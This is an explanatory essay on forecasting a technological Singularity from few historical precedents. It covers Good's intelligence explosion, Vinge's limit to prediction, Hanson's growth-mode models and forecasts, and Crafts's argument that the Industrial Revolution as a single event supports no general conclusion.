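# Forecasting the Singularity from a single precedent

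## What the Singularity is and which past events it is compared with

The technological Singularity is a proposed future break in history, after which machine intelligence would make change far faster. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in roughly this way in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". According to the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term itself in a 1983 opinion article, and Vinge's 1993 essay and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, made it more widely known.

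Nobody has observed a Singularity, so people who forecast one look for past events that resemble it. The usual candidates are the appearance of animal brains, the evolution of the human brain, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Writers disagree about how many of these count as precedents, partly because they disagree about history, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "Singularity", which covers several different claims. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and noted that Vinge's 1993 essay uses more than one of them. The argument from precedent mostly concerns three: a feedback loop among intelligent machines, a limit to what people can predict, and a jump in the growth rate of the world economy.

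### The intelligence explosion

The idea of the feedback loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and identifies Turing as a forerunner, since he predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers.

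Whether the loop runs away depends on a number that Good did not estimate, though he took the runaway as beyond question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows or dies out depending on how many further neutrons each neutron releases on average. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement to an AI system makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) = 2 before it dies out. If *k* is above 1, each round is bigger than the last until something outside the loop, such as a physical limit, stops it. Good's reasoning gives grounds for expecting such a loop to exist, but it is much less help in determining whether *k* is above or below 1.

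Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, the sum of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. Physics rules this out, so Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for Good's loop, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

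The mathematical sense of the word has still caused confusion. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and *X* never reaches infinity. If φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so the growth rate rises as *X* rises, and *X* reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg observes that few people, if any, believe this would literally happen, but some critics have dismissed the whole idea of the Singularity as unphysical because they thought the name implied it. A hyperbolic curve can still fit the data well for a long time before it stops applying.

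Current writers keep Good's term but break the loop into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by the work AI would have to take over: improving software alone, improving software and chip technology, or doing both and also producing the chips.

### The limit to prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, identified the Singularity with the arrival of superhuman intelligence, however it came about. Besides AI, he listed as possible routes computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point. He thought science-fiction writers, who try to imagine technology in detail, had met this problem first.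 They could once set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead, he wrote, but their extrapolations now failed much sooner.

Vinge offered a date for the Singularity, so the limit on prediction applies only to what happens afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the strong version of the claim in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To know what a superhuman mind would do, a person would have to be at least as intelligent, just as anyone who could reliably predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play at its level. But a spectator who cannot predict a single move may still be fairly sure who will win, and a weaker version of the claim leaves room for such coarse forecasts.

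### The jump in the growth rate

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of long eras, in each of which the thing that was growing doubled at a roughly fixed interval. Each era is a growth mode, the interval is its doubling time, and a change to a faster mode is a transition. Hanson uses "Singularity" to mean the next transition, which would appear in economic statistics.

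Hanson argues that machines able to do most mental work as well as people would be enough for a Singularity, because factories could produce them far faster than parents and schools can raise workers, and because the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows. Yudkowsky therefore insists that a general economic speedup and the intelligence explosion are different theses. He points out that Hanson's model of an economy run on copied human minds contains no agent smarter than any living human, and so does not address Good's question.

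A jump between modes also differs from the smooth acceleration that Kurzweil describes, in which progress follows a predictable curve. One such curve is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. Yudkowsky argues in his 2007 post that anyone who extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable and that superhuman designers would not change the pace. Both assumptions are false under the strong forms of the other theories.

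### The candidate precedents

Each of these claims needs its own kind of precedent. Vinge's was "the rise of humankind." He reasoned that animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster than a human brain would differ from people roughly as people differ from other animals. He presented this only as an analogy.

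The human brain is again the nearest case for the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky treats its evolution as evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve. But natural selection made those improvements, not the brains themselves. He notes that farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people could not use them to get larger brains or faster neurons. Strictly speaking, then, Good's loop has no precedent, and the evolution of the brain is relevant to only one part of it.

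The growth jump has the best-documented precedents, because economists can estimate past populations and output from the traces they left. The dates in the table come from *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), and the growth rates come from Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article.

| Event | Approximate date | What changed | Possible precedent for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | Brains began to grow, and doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared | A growth jump, if brain size counts as the thing that grows |
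| Human brains | 2 million years ago | Human ancestors began to live by hunting and gathering; their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years | A limit to prediction (Vinge); part of an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky); a growth jump (Hanson) |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as before | A growth jump; more loosely, a limit to prediction |
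| Industry | 200 years ago | World output came to double about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast as before | A growth jump; more loosely, a limit to prediction |

The looser entries in the last column rest on Hanson's remark that the modern economy would stupefy a Roman merchant as much as the Roman economy would have baffled a caveman. This is a milder failure of foresight than the one Vinge describes, because someone could have explained a factory to the merchant, whereas Vinge's comparison is with an animal that could not follow any explanation.

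The remark that "we have only one case" can mean at least two things. An economist probably means the Industrial Revolution, the one great acceleration for which there are reasonable figures. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion probably means the evolution of human beings. Evidence against using one of these as a guide to the future has little bearing on the other.

Hanson counts "perhaps four" past transitions, the four in the table, of which the Industrial Revolution is his clearest example. He is less confident in the earlier ones. The growth model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) has three modes (hunting, farming and industry) and therefore two transitions. He considers the identification of anything earlier very speculative, which is why the IEEE Spectrum article calls the next transition "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth".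 In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky (2021) regards only the speedup of the last two centuries or so as undisputed, and allows that it may have been part of one continuous acceleration with no separate modes.

### Forecasting from a class of cases

Hanson calls his method the outside view, a term he takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An outside view is a forecast made from the record of similar cases, called the reference class, whereas an inside view is made from the details and causes of the case at hand. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo reported that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past.

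Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, illustrates this with a textbook that he and some colleagues set out to write in the 1970s. The team took the inside view when they guessed from their outline and finished chapters that they needed about two more years, but the book took eight years. They got an outside view when Kahneman asked the curriculum expert among them how similar teams (the reference class) had fared. He replied that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

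Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Choosing the class was easy for the textbook project, because the expert could think of quite a few teams doing the same job. A forecaster of the Singularity has between zero and four cases, depending on how the Singularity is defined, and has to argue that each belongs in the class.

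### Changing one's mind on evidence

How far a case should move a forecast is a question of probability, and three terms are enough to state it. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing some piece of evidence: someone in a windowless office might put the chance of rain at one in four. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false: a colleague's wet umbrella might be six times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. The posterior is the probability after the evidence has had its effect: having seen the umbrella, the office worker should put the chance of rain at two in three. The calculation is simplest in odds:

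posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One chance in four is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplied by 6, that becomes 2 to 1, or two in three.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a theory's probability unchanged, however dramatic the evidence is. The Industrial Revolution therefore bears on a theory of growth only if the theory makes that event more or less probable than its rivals do. A prior of zero also stays at zero, whatever the evidence. According to an article on Gizmodo, Good, as a consistent Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any turned up.

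### Three views of a single precedent

People hold roughly three views on what we can learn from so short a record. Some think a unique event supports no general conclusion, as the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued about the Industrial Revolution. Hanson and those who follow him think history contains several transitions, whose size and spacing give a rough guide to the next. Others think a person can learn enough from one case by studying it closely, if they already have a good domain theory (background knowledge of how the field works).

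The best-known slogan for this last position comes from Venkatesh Rao's essay *Learning from One Data Point* (2010), which is not about the Singularity. Rao defends thinking hard about a single case against colleagues who gather data to avoid thinking. His examples are chess endgames, customer interviews and the subject lines of marketing emails. In chess, the domain theory is the rules of the game, which anyone can look up. To apply Rao's argument to the Industrial Revolution or the human brain, a forecaster has to supply a theory of how economies or minds speed up, and defend it separately.

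## The view that a unique event supports no general conclusion

By the mid-1970s economic historians had offered many reasons why the Industrial Revolution began in England and not in France, the leading power on the Continent. Some blamed traditional farming on the Continent, some credited the English personality, and some thought a labour shortage had pushed the English to invent machines. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, Crafts (1975, published 1977) argued that their question has no answer. The paper is about eighteenth-century Europe, but its reasoning applies to any attempt to draw a general lesson from a single event.

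Crafts first narrowed the question so that he could discuss it precisely. Following other historians, he took the revolution to have begun in the cotton industry with two English machines for spinning thread, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. The question of why England was first then became why these "decisive innovations" appeared in England before France. He openly assumed that France would have had the first industrial revolution if French inventors had built the machines first.

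### One observation

If historians had a covering law, a universal rule of the form "whenever A, then B", they could explain England's lead by showing that England met condition A and France did not. Crafts pointed out that economists have no such rule for industrialisation. They could not derive one from the Industrial Revolution, because it was an uncontrolled experiment that nobody can repeat.

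A regression is more modest, because it looks for an average relationship and tolerates exceptions. In outline it would be:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ + e

Here *Y* is the date of the decisive inventions and each *X* is a proposed cause, such as the level of wages. The coefficient on each cause is how much the date would change if that cause changed and the others stayed the same. The error term, *e*, covers whatever the listed causes don't explain. Estimating the coefficients requires more observations than coefficients, and there is only one observation. Even with a single cause, the coefficient can't be estimated, because a line of any slope can pass through one point.

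A supposed cause may therefore have worked in the opposite direction. Historians tend to credit a feature of the English economy because England had it and industrialized first. But the same outcome could have occurred even if that feature held England back.

The error term is a separate difficulty. Crafts thought most historians treated it as a measure of their own ignorance and assumed that, if they knew enough, they would see why England had to come first. He proposed that some of it was real chance, which would remain even if they knew every cause. He noticed that historians who agreed on little else described invention as an uncertain search. Prices and profits affect how hard people look, and existing knowledge affects what they can find, but none of these determines when they succeed. British ironmasters, for instance, began looking in the 1730s for a way to make wrought iron with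 mineral fuel and took half a century to find one.

The winner of a one-off race may not have been the favourite if chance played a part. Crafts compared it to a football match. In the 1932–33 FA Cup, the small club Walsall beat Arsenal, one of the best teams in England, 2–0. Few people would conclude that Walsall would have won most of a long series of games. England's lead over France is also one of a range of possible results, and nobody can observe the others. Crafts also wrote that we can infer nothing from the outcome about England's chances beforehand. This is a little too strong, since a win is at least weak evidence that the winner was the better side.

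He was warning against the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). A historian knows that England came first, assumes that something about England must have been better, and treats whatever differences turn up as causes. Crafts quoted the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron on W. W. Rostow, who theorized that economies take off once certain preconditions are complete. According to Gerschenkron, Rostow inferred that the preconditions were complete from the fact that growth had started.

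This reasoning does harm because England was not obviously ahead of France. In the figures that Crafts took from Rostow, total production grew by 67 per cent in Britain and 69 per cent in France between 1700 and 1780. France granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, and French inventors came very close to the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Crafts claimed only that nobody had shown England to be the more likely winner, not that France was.

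He also explained how a lucky winner could later look inevitable. Making one decisive invention may greatly raise a country's chance of making the next, so England could have been far ahead in 1790 without having been the favourite in 1740.

### Where and when

Crafts insisted on separating "why England?" from "why in the eighteenth century?" He thought the first question was misconceived but saw some use in the second. Someone in 1700 might have had good reason to think that the decisive inventions would almost certainly appear somewhere by 1800, without any idea where.

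A breakthrough can be almost certain even when it is uncertain which country will make it first. Suppose, for illustration, that in any given year English inventors had a 2 per cent chance of making the breakthrough and French inventors had a 3 per cent chance. The chance that someone would make it within a hundred years is then more than 99 per cent, but England would come first only about two times in five. If England did come first, a historian could correctly explain why Europe was ready for the breakthrough, but would be wrong to claim that England was bound to beat France.

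The second question is the one that matters for forecasting another transition. A forecaster wants to know whether machine intelligence will bring another jump in growth, and how soon, and cares much less about which country will be first. So the main part of Crafts's argument addresses the question that matters less to a forecaster.

The timing is still hard to explain. Anyone asking "why England?" can compare it with France, but to explain the date one would want other periods in which conditions were similar and nothing happened. Near misses help a little. The French attempts at a jenny suggest that by the middle of the century the machine was within reach of more than one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton made a broader case by collecting discoveries that several people had made independently.

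Near misses only show that an invention was likely given what people already knew. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, argued that this background knowledge was the real accident. If Edison had never lived, someone else might have made the light bulb. But Mokyr thought that if the West had never discovered electricity, other cultures would probably never have made a light bulb, and that without the West humanity would probably never have seen digital computers. Other historians may find this too confident about civilisations that never had the chance. But his argument means that the near-certainty in the example above assumes Europe as it was in 1700, and we again have only one case from which to judge how likely the world was to produce such a Europe.

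A forecaster also needs a more precise answer than a historian does. Crafts thought that if the inventions were almost certain to come within the century, their exact date did not matter much. The economist Chris Blattman, who has suggested on his blog that Britain's lead may be "all in the error term", regards even 200 years as a short time in the history of technology. That is reasonable when looking back over thousands of years, but it does little to help a forecaster decide whether the next transition is ten years away or a hundred.

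### Landes and the case for deep causes

David Landes, one of the historians whose explanations Crafts had criticised, expected much more from comparing countries. He had written that, if history is the laboratory of the social sciences, Europe's economic past should provide some rewarding experiments. He returned to the subject in a 1994 article in the *Economic History Review* on how much room there is for accident in history. According to Mokyr's summary, Landes insisted that major events in economic history must have deep causes, rooted in the structure of a society. *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (Landes, 1995), a three-page reply to Crafts, continued the exchange.

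Mokyr thinks Landes's principle must be wrong as a general rule, though it does seem odd that so large a change should depend on which of a few inventors happened to succeed. In 1845 a ship from the United States happened to carry a few spores of potato blight to Flanders. The blight reached Ireland, and its effects on the Irish economy were still visible in 1950. Mokyr concedes that it is harder to argue for accident in the history of technology.

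Landes's principle is also compatible with much of what Crafts said. Deep causes could have made Europe ready for an industrial revolution, and England could still have been first by luck. To show that England was more likely than France to industrialise first, Landes would need a deep cause that England had and France lacked, and some evidence for it besides the fact that England was first.

Mokyr (2021), in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, described Crafts's paper as only partly tongue in cheek and argued that Britain led because it had more and better skilled craftsmen, such as instrument-makers and millwrights. In the 1790s a Frenchman named Senot, whose first name historians do not know, designed a screw-cutting lathe a few years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay devised a similar one. Nobody built Senot's machine, while Maudslay became famous and trained some of the best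 engineers of the next generation.

If that case is typical, Crafts's opening assumption is doubtful, because France could have had an invention first and made nothing of it. His football match may also be the wrong comparison. In his *Editor's Introduction* to a collection on the period, Mokyr remarks that the Industrial Revolution did not, strictly speaking, "happen", and that historians later gave the name to a series of events. A long series of inventions and small improvements is more like a league season than a single match, and over a season luck tends to even out. Crafts's point about early luck answers this, because if every win pays for better players, one lucky win early in the season can decide the title. The disagreement therefore depends on how much each success helped the next, and we can't work that out just from knowing which country came first.

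Crafts had imagined settling the matter by running a model of each economy many times to find the range of dates at which the inventions might have appeared. Voigtländer and Voth (2006) built a similar model in *Why England?*, though they measured the shift of workers into manufacturing, not the date of any invention. In their model, harvests vary at random with the weather. A run of good harvests raises incomes, so people buy more manufactured goods and manufacturers accumulate more equipment, which improves with use. They ran the model 1,000 times for England from 1700 to 1850, then did the same with conditions in France and China. England started richer, with an estimated 23 per cent of its workers in manufacturing against 16 per cent in France (leaving out services).

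In the median English run, 49 per cent of workers were in manufacturing by 1850, while the French average was 36.5 per cent. France had a less than one-in-four chance of moving into manufacturing faster than Britain. China had almost no chance, because its best run was markedly worse than any English run. Voigtländer and Voth took this as partial support for Crafts. England's actual record was in the better half of its possible outcomes, and they suspected that historians who studied France's "failure" had found causes for what was only bad luck.

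However, even a thousand runs of a model add no new historical observations. Voigtländer and Voth fitted their model to the English economy of 1700 and to what happened there by 1850, so their odds depend on that one case and on their theory of how growth works. Birth rates matter a great deal in that theory. When they gave England Chinese birth rates, income per head fell in the median run and fewer than 5 per cent of workers ended up in manufacturing. Another theory might fit the English record equally well and give France better odds.

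### Countries that copied

Crafts considered counting each country that industrialised after Britain as another observation, but expected this to fail. There would still be few countries relative to the number of proposed causes, and the causes would tend to occur together, so a regression could not separate their effects.

A more basic problem is that the later countries imitated the first. France did much of its industrialising after the Napoleonic Wars, when England already had a large technological lead and France had English technology to copy and compete against. The copying often involved migration. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, describe a steady flow of highly skilled English artisans into France from the middle of the eighteenth century, which grew after 1815. These artisans helped develop the French cotton industry and railways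 and introduced new ways of working iron.

Observations count separately only if one outcome does not affect another. If a new virus passes from an animal to one person and then spreads to a thousand others, doctors have a thousand cases for studying how the disease spreads but only one for estimating how often such a virus jumps from animals to people. The later industrial countries are like the thousand patients. They show how industry spreads and what hinders it, but provide very little evidence of how often it starts on its own.

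The comparison has limits, because the followers did not simply copy British industrialisation. O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, writes that historians no longer think such models of diffusion suit mainland Europe, the United States or East Asia, where each economy took its own path. British manufacturers had also borrowed a good deal from abroad, including skills in bleaching, dyeing and printing cotton that people had perfected in India, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and France. This makes the followers more interesting to study but not independent, and if anything it makes the British case less self-contained too.

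A forecaster also cannot get a clean comparison from places that kept the new technology out. Mokyr suggests that Afghanistan, North Korea and Burma show roughly what the world might have looked like without the rise of the West. He adds that they are not a representative sample, and that Western influence, or the reaction against it, has affected them too. After one country had industrialised, nobody could find out whether any other would have done so on its own.

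### Forty-one counties

Another way to get more observations is to divide the event into parts. Kelly and colleagues did this with the 41 counties of England, some of which industrialised quickly while others lost the industry they had. They tested mainly whether wages in the 1760s and the supply of mechanical skill before the factories came could explain the share of each county's men who worked in textiles in 1831.

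Nobody counted mechanics in the 1790s, so the researchers used the 1851 census, which recorded occupations and birthplaces. For each county, they calculated the share of mechanics and toolmakers among men aged 60 and over who had been born there. Most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s, under masters who had trained a generation earlier.

Skill, wages and access to markets together accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment. A county with 1 per cent more mechanical skill had about 2 per cent more of its men in textiles, and one with 1 per cent higher wages had about 6 per cent fewer. Literacy and the number of local banks explained little or no further variation. The same was true of distance from coal, since early textile machinery made little use of steam.

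Causation could have run the other way, with new mills attracting mechanics to a county. To test this, Kelly and colleagues used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, which they assumed would be low where metalworkers were already plentiful. When they estimated skill from these earlier prices, the results hardly changed. This test works only if apprenticeship prices had no other connection with the later growth of textiles, which is plausible but impossible to check directly. Skill and low wages explained little in trades whose technology was not changing, such as shoemaking and food processing, as one would expect if they mattered because of the new machines.

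With 41 observations, researchers can estimate the kind of coefficients that Crafts could not get from one. The estimates also support his warning that a supposed cause may have had the opposite effect. Several historians had attributed England's lead to scarce, expensive labour, but within England the mills grew where labour was cheap. That does not quite refute them, because high wages across a whole country could encourage people to invent machines even if manufacturers then put the machines in its poorer counties. But it does show that we cannot safely assume that everything England had helped it.

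A regression across counties cannot measure the effect of a cause that was equally present in all 41, because there is no county without it to compare. The effect becomes part of the constant, a₀. Kelly and colleagues list several conditions that were largely national, including weak guilds, a flexible apprenticeship system and a navy that bought large quantities of metal goods. They say they have not shown that low wages and mechanical skill caused the Industrial Revolution, which they regard as a long process that depended on many historical accidents.

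All 41 counties also shared the same century and the same industrial revolution. Comparing them helps explain why mills went up in Lancashire and not in the south, but it cannot show how often industrial revolutions happen. Broadberry (2011) notes that theorists and historians of growth still disagree over whether to study particular countries or the whole world. Estimating how often transitions happen requires studying the whole world, because industry spread from where it began before anyone could see whether it would arise independently elsewhere. At that level the Industrial Revolution is a single observation, and a forecaster who wants another has to go back at least as far as the start of farming.

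## The view that history holds several transitions that can be extrapolated

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he began in 1998 and revised several times in 2000, Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of everything people had produced over about two million years. He then used the past jumps between growth modes to estimate the size and date of the next jump. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has also studied long-run growth, he was the first to look at economic output over such a long period. Earlier writers had looked at population.

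### Fifty-four estimates

Economists have direct estimates of world output for only the last century or two. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimated earlier output from population, which scholars can trace much further back. For most of history people lived near subsistence, and gains in production mostly went into feeding more people. DeLong assumed a linear relation between the population growth rate and output per person, and used it to estimate output as far back as 1 million BC.

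Hanson used this series but dropped DeLong's figures from before 10,000 BC, which came from one author's speculations in 1960. He replaced them with two estimates from a genetic study by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. He expressed each as the number of people that output could have supported at subsistence.

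Only two of the 54 points fall in the first 99 per cent of the period. If the population rose from 10,000 to about 4 million by the start of farming, it doubled between eight and nine times, or about once every 230,000 years. The half-million estimate is close to what steady growth would give, which offers some support for it, but one point in the middle can't show whether growth was steady on either side. Hawks and colleagues claimed only that they "cannot reject exponential growth", not that they had found it.

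### Adding the modes together

Hanson's first model treats world output *W* at time *t* as a sum of parts that each grow at their own fixed rate:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each *D* is a doubling time, and each *A* sets how large that part was at the start. A fast-growing part can stay unnoticed for a long time. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every hundred years and a new one of a single unit doubles every ten. After fifty years the new economy is only about 2 per cent as large as the old one. It overtakes the old one after about 111 years, and the whole economy's growth then approaches the new rate.

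Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that an error of 10 per cent counts equally in the Stone Age and in 1990. Four parts fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, while the best single hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Three were easy to identify as hunting, farming and industry. The fourth had a doubling time of 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found it hard to interpret and thought it appeared only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of the parts allows.

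### Letting the modes interact

A plain sum assumes that the old and new economies exist side by side without affecting each other. Hanson's second model, which he preferred, drops that assumption. It combines the old part *x* and the new part *y* with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If the power *a* is 1, total output is the plain sum of the two parts. If *a* is very large, total output is just the larger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly when the new part overtakes the old one. If *a* is close to zero, the growth rate changes slowly from the old value to the new one.

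With this formula Hanson could leave out the unexplained 58-year part. The power for the start of farming was 2.4, a sharp transition, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land. The power for industry was 0.094, a very gradual transition. Hanson suggested that farming and industry had helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms. The average error was 1.7 per cent, only slightly better than before, with the same number of adjustable values.

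| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest part from (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Largest part from (CES) | Growth in output due to the mode (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings, about 480 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings, about 190 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none | none |
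| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 doublings, about 590 times, by 2000 |

The forecast depends on two regularities. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, and each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

The last row is odd, because in the CES model industry does not become the larger part until 2020, and its doubling time of 6.3 years is much shorter than the roughly 15 years in which the world economy was actually doubling. Hanson explained that the world was still in the middle of a long transition. If so, growth should have kept speeding up, and the fitted values imply that the doubling time fell from about 19 years in 1950 to about 14 in 2000. But in a later IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson described growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady and found little sign of recent acceleration. He used different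 figures there, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to doubt the 6.3 years from which his fastest forecasts start.

Hanson also had to explain why an economy capable of faster growth had not grown faster earlier. His simplest explanation was that a new mode can't work until the economy is large or dense enough, or has the right technology. If so, the new mode should exist on a small scale before it affects the totals. He thought science might be an example. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was still taking about a century to double. He regarded this as weak evidence, and other measures of science grew at different rates, with the number of important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10.

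### From the past jumps to the next one

To make a forecast, Hanson assumed that each transition involves a new random draw of two numbers from fixed distributions. One is the factor by which growth speeds up, and the other is how many times output doubles before the next transition. Past values are then samples from the same distributions as future ones.

In the CES model, the doubling time falls from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, a speed-up of about 144 times. If the next mode is faster than industry by the same factor, its doubling time is 6.3 years divided by 144, or about 2.3 weeks. Using the speed-up from hunting to farming instead gives 1.3 weeks. Hanson added an earlier jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers, which gives 2.1 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The plain sum, fitted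 to the same 54 points, gives doubling times of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which jump the next one resembles.

The dates vary even more. One version of the calculation assumes that each mode doubles a similar number of times while it is the largest. Farming doubled about 7.6 times, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each, starting in 2020, end in 2067. The count for hunting gives 2075, and the count for brain growth gives 2120. When Hanson instead counted the growth that each mode added to world output, the same model gave 1976, 1996 or 2072. The plain sum gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Two of these methods therefore give at least one date before he wrote the paper.

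Hanson considered a transition that first became noticeable in 2041 and led to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. The growth rate that year would be 6 per cent higher than before (4.24 per cent instead of 4 per cent, for example), which few people would find alarming. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040. He doubted that such growth could last long before it reached physical limits. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, a growth mode that lasted twenty doublings would be over in forty years.

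Hanson tested the models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to forecast the next century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The CES model predicted a factor of 22, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost unchanged. He concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates.

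But by 1900 the Industrial Revolution was well under way, so this tests whether the models can follow a transition that has already begun. A harder test is to forecast from 1700, when the start of farming was the only precedent. Using Hanson's CES figures, a forecaster would have expected the next mode to double every 3.7 years and to arrive around AD 3200. The growth rate is too high by a factor of two to four, which is respectable for a guess from one case, but the date is more than a thousand years late.

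### How firmly Hanson held the forecast

Hanson's forecast became more extreme as he worked on it, but his wording became more careful. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message he sent to an email list in June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the May 2000 version, he gave a doubling time of weeks and wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. This became "could see" in the final version, as quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*. In the abstract he wrote in December 2000, he claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the century, with a doubling time of days.

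"Weakly" seems right, given how much depends on the choice of model. Karnofsky finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but adds that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. Hanson had reached a later date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), where he argued from the supply of and demand for investment that a fast mode might arrive in about a century and a half.

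In 2008 he restated the case for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, using simpler speed-ups of 250 times for farming and 60 times for industry. The hunting economy had doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times, and the industrial economy already ten times. If the number of doublings is similar in each era, he wrote, "we seem already overdue for another transition". The new economy would double in between a week and a month.

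The range of a week to a month doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. The same factors give roughly a week to a month if one starts from the CES model's 6.3 years. Hanson's date also seems to be based on that model. He wrote that if the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition will come around 2075. Six more doublings of 15 years each would take until the late 2090s, whereas the CES model had given 2072.

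The published article also sounds more confident than Hanson was. It opens with him expecting a break "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, in which such a break "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

In his later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argued that if the start of farming was as smooth as the Industrial Revolution, growth should have sped up gradually from about 100,000 years ago, without the separate revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists had placed 50,000 years ago. He cited new finds in support, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden leap 50,000 years ago, but they fit poorly with his 2000 paper, in which the start of farming was a much sharper transition than the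 Industrial Revolution. They would also fit the view that growth sped up continuously and that there were never any separate modes.

### Smaller gains for those who go first

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson also argued from these few cases that the first to adopt a new mode always gain from it, but that their advantage has shrunk with each transition. He therefore expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality, and nothing like a single AI in a basement taking over the world.

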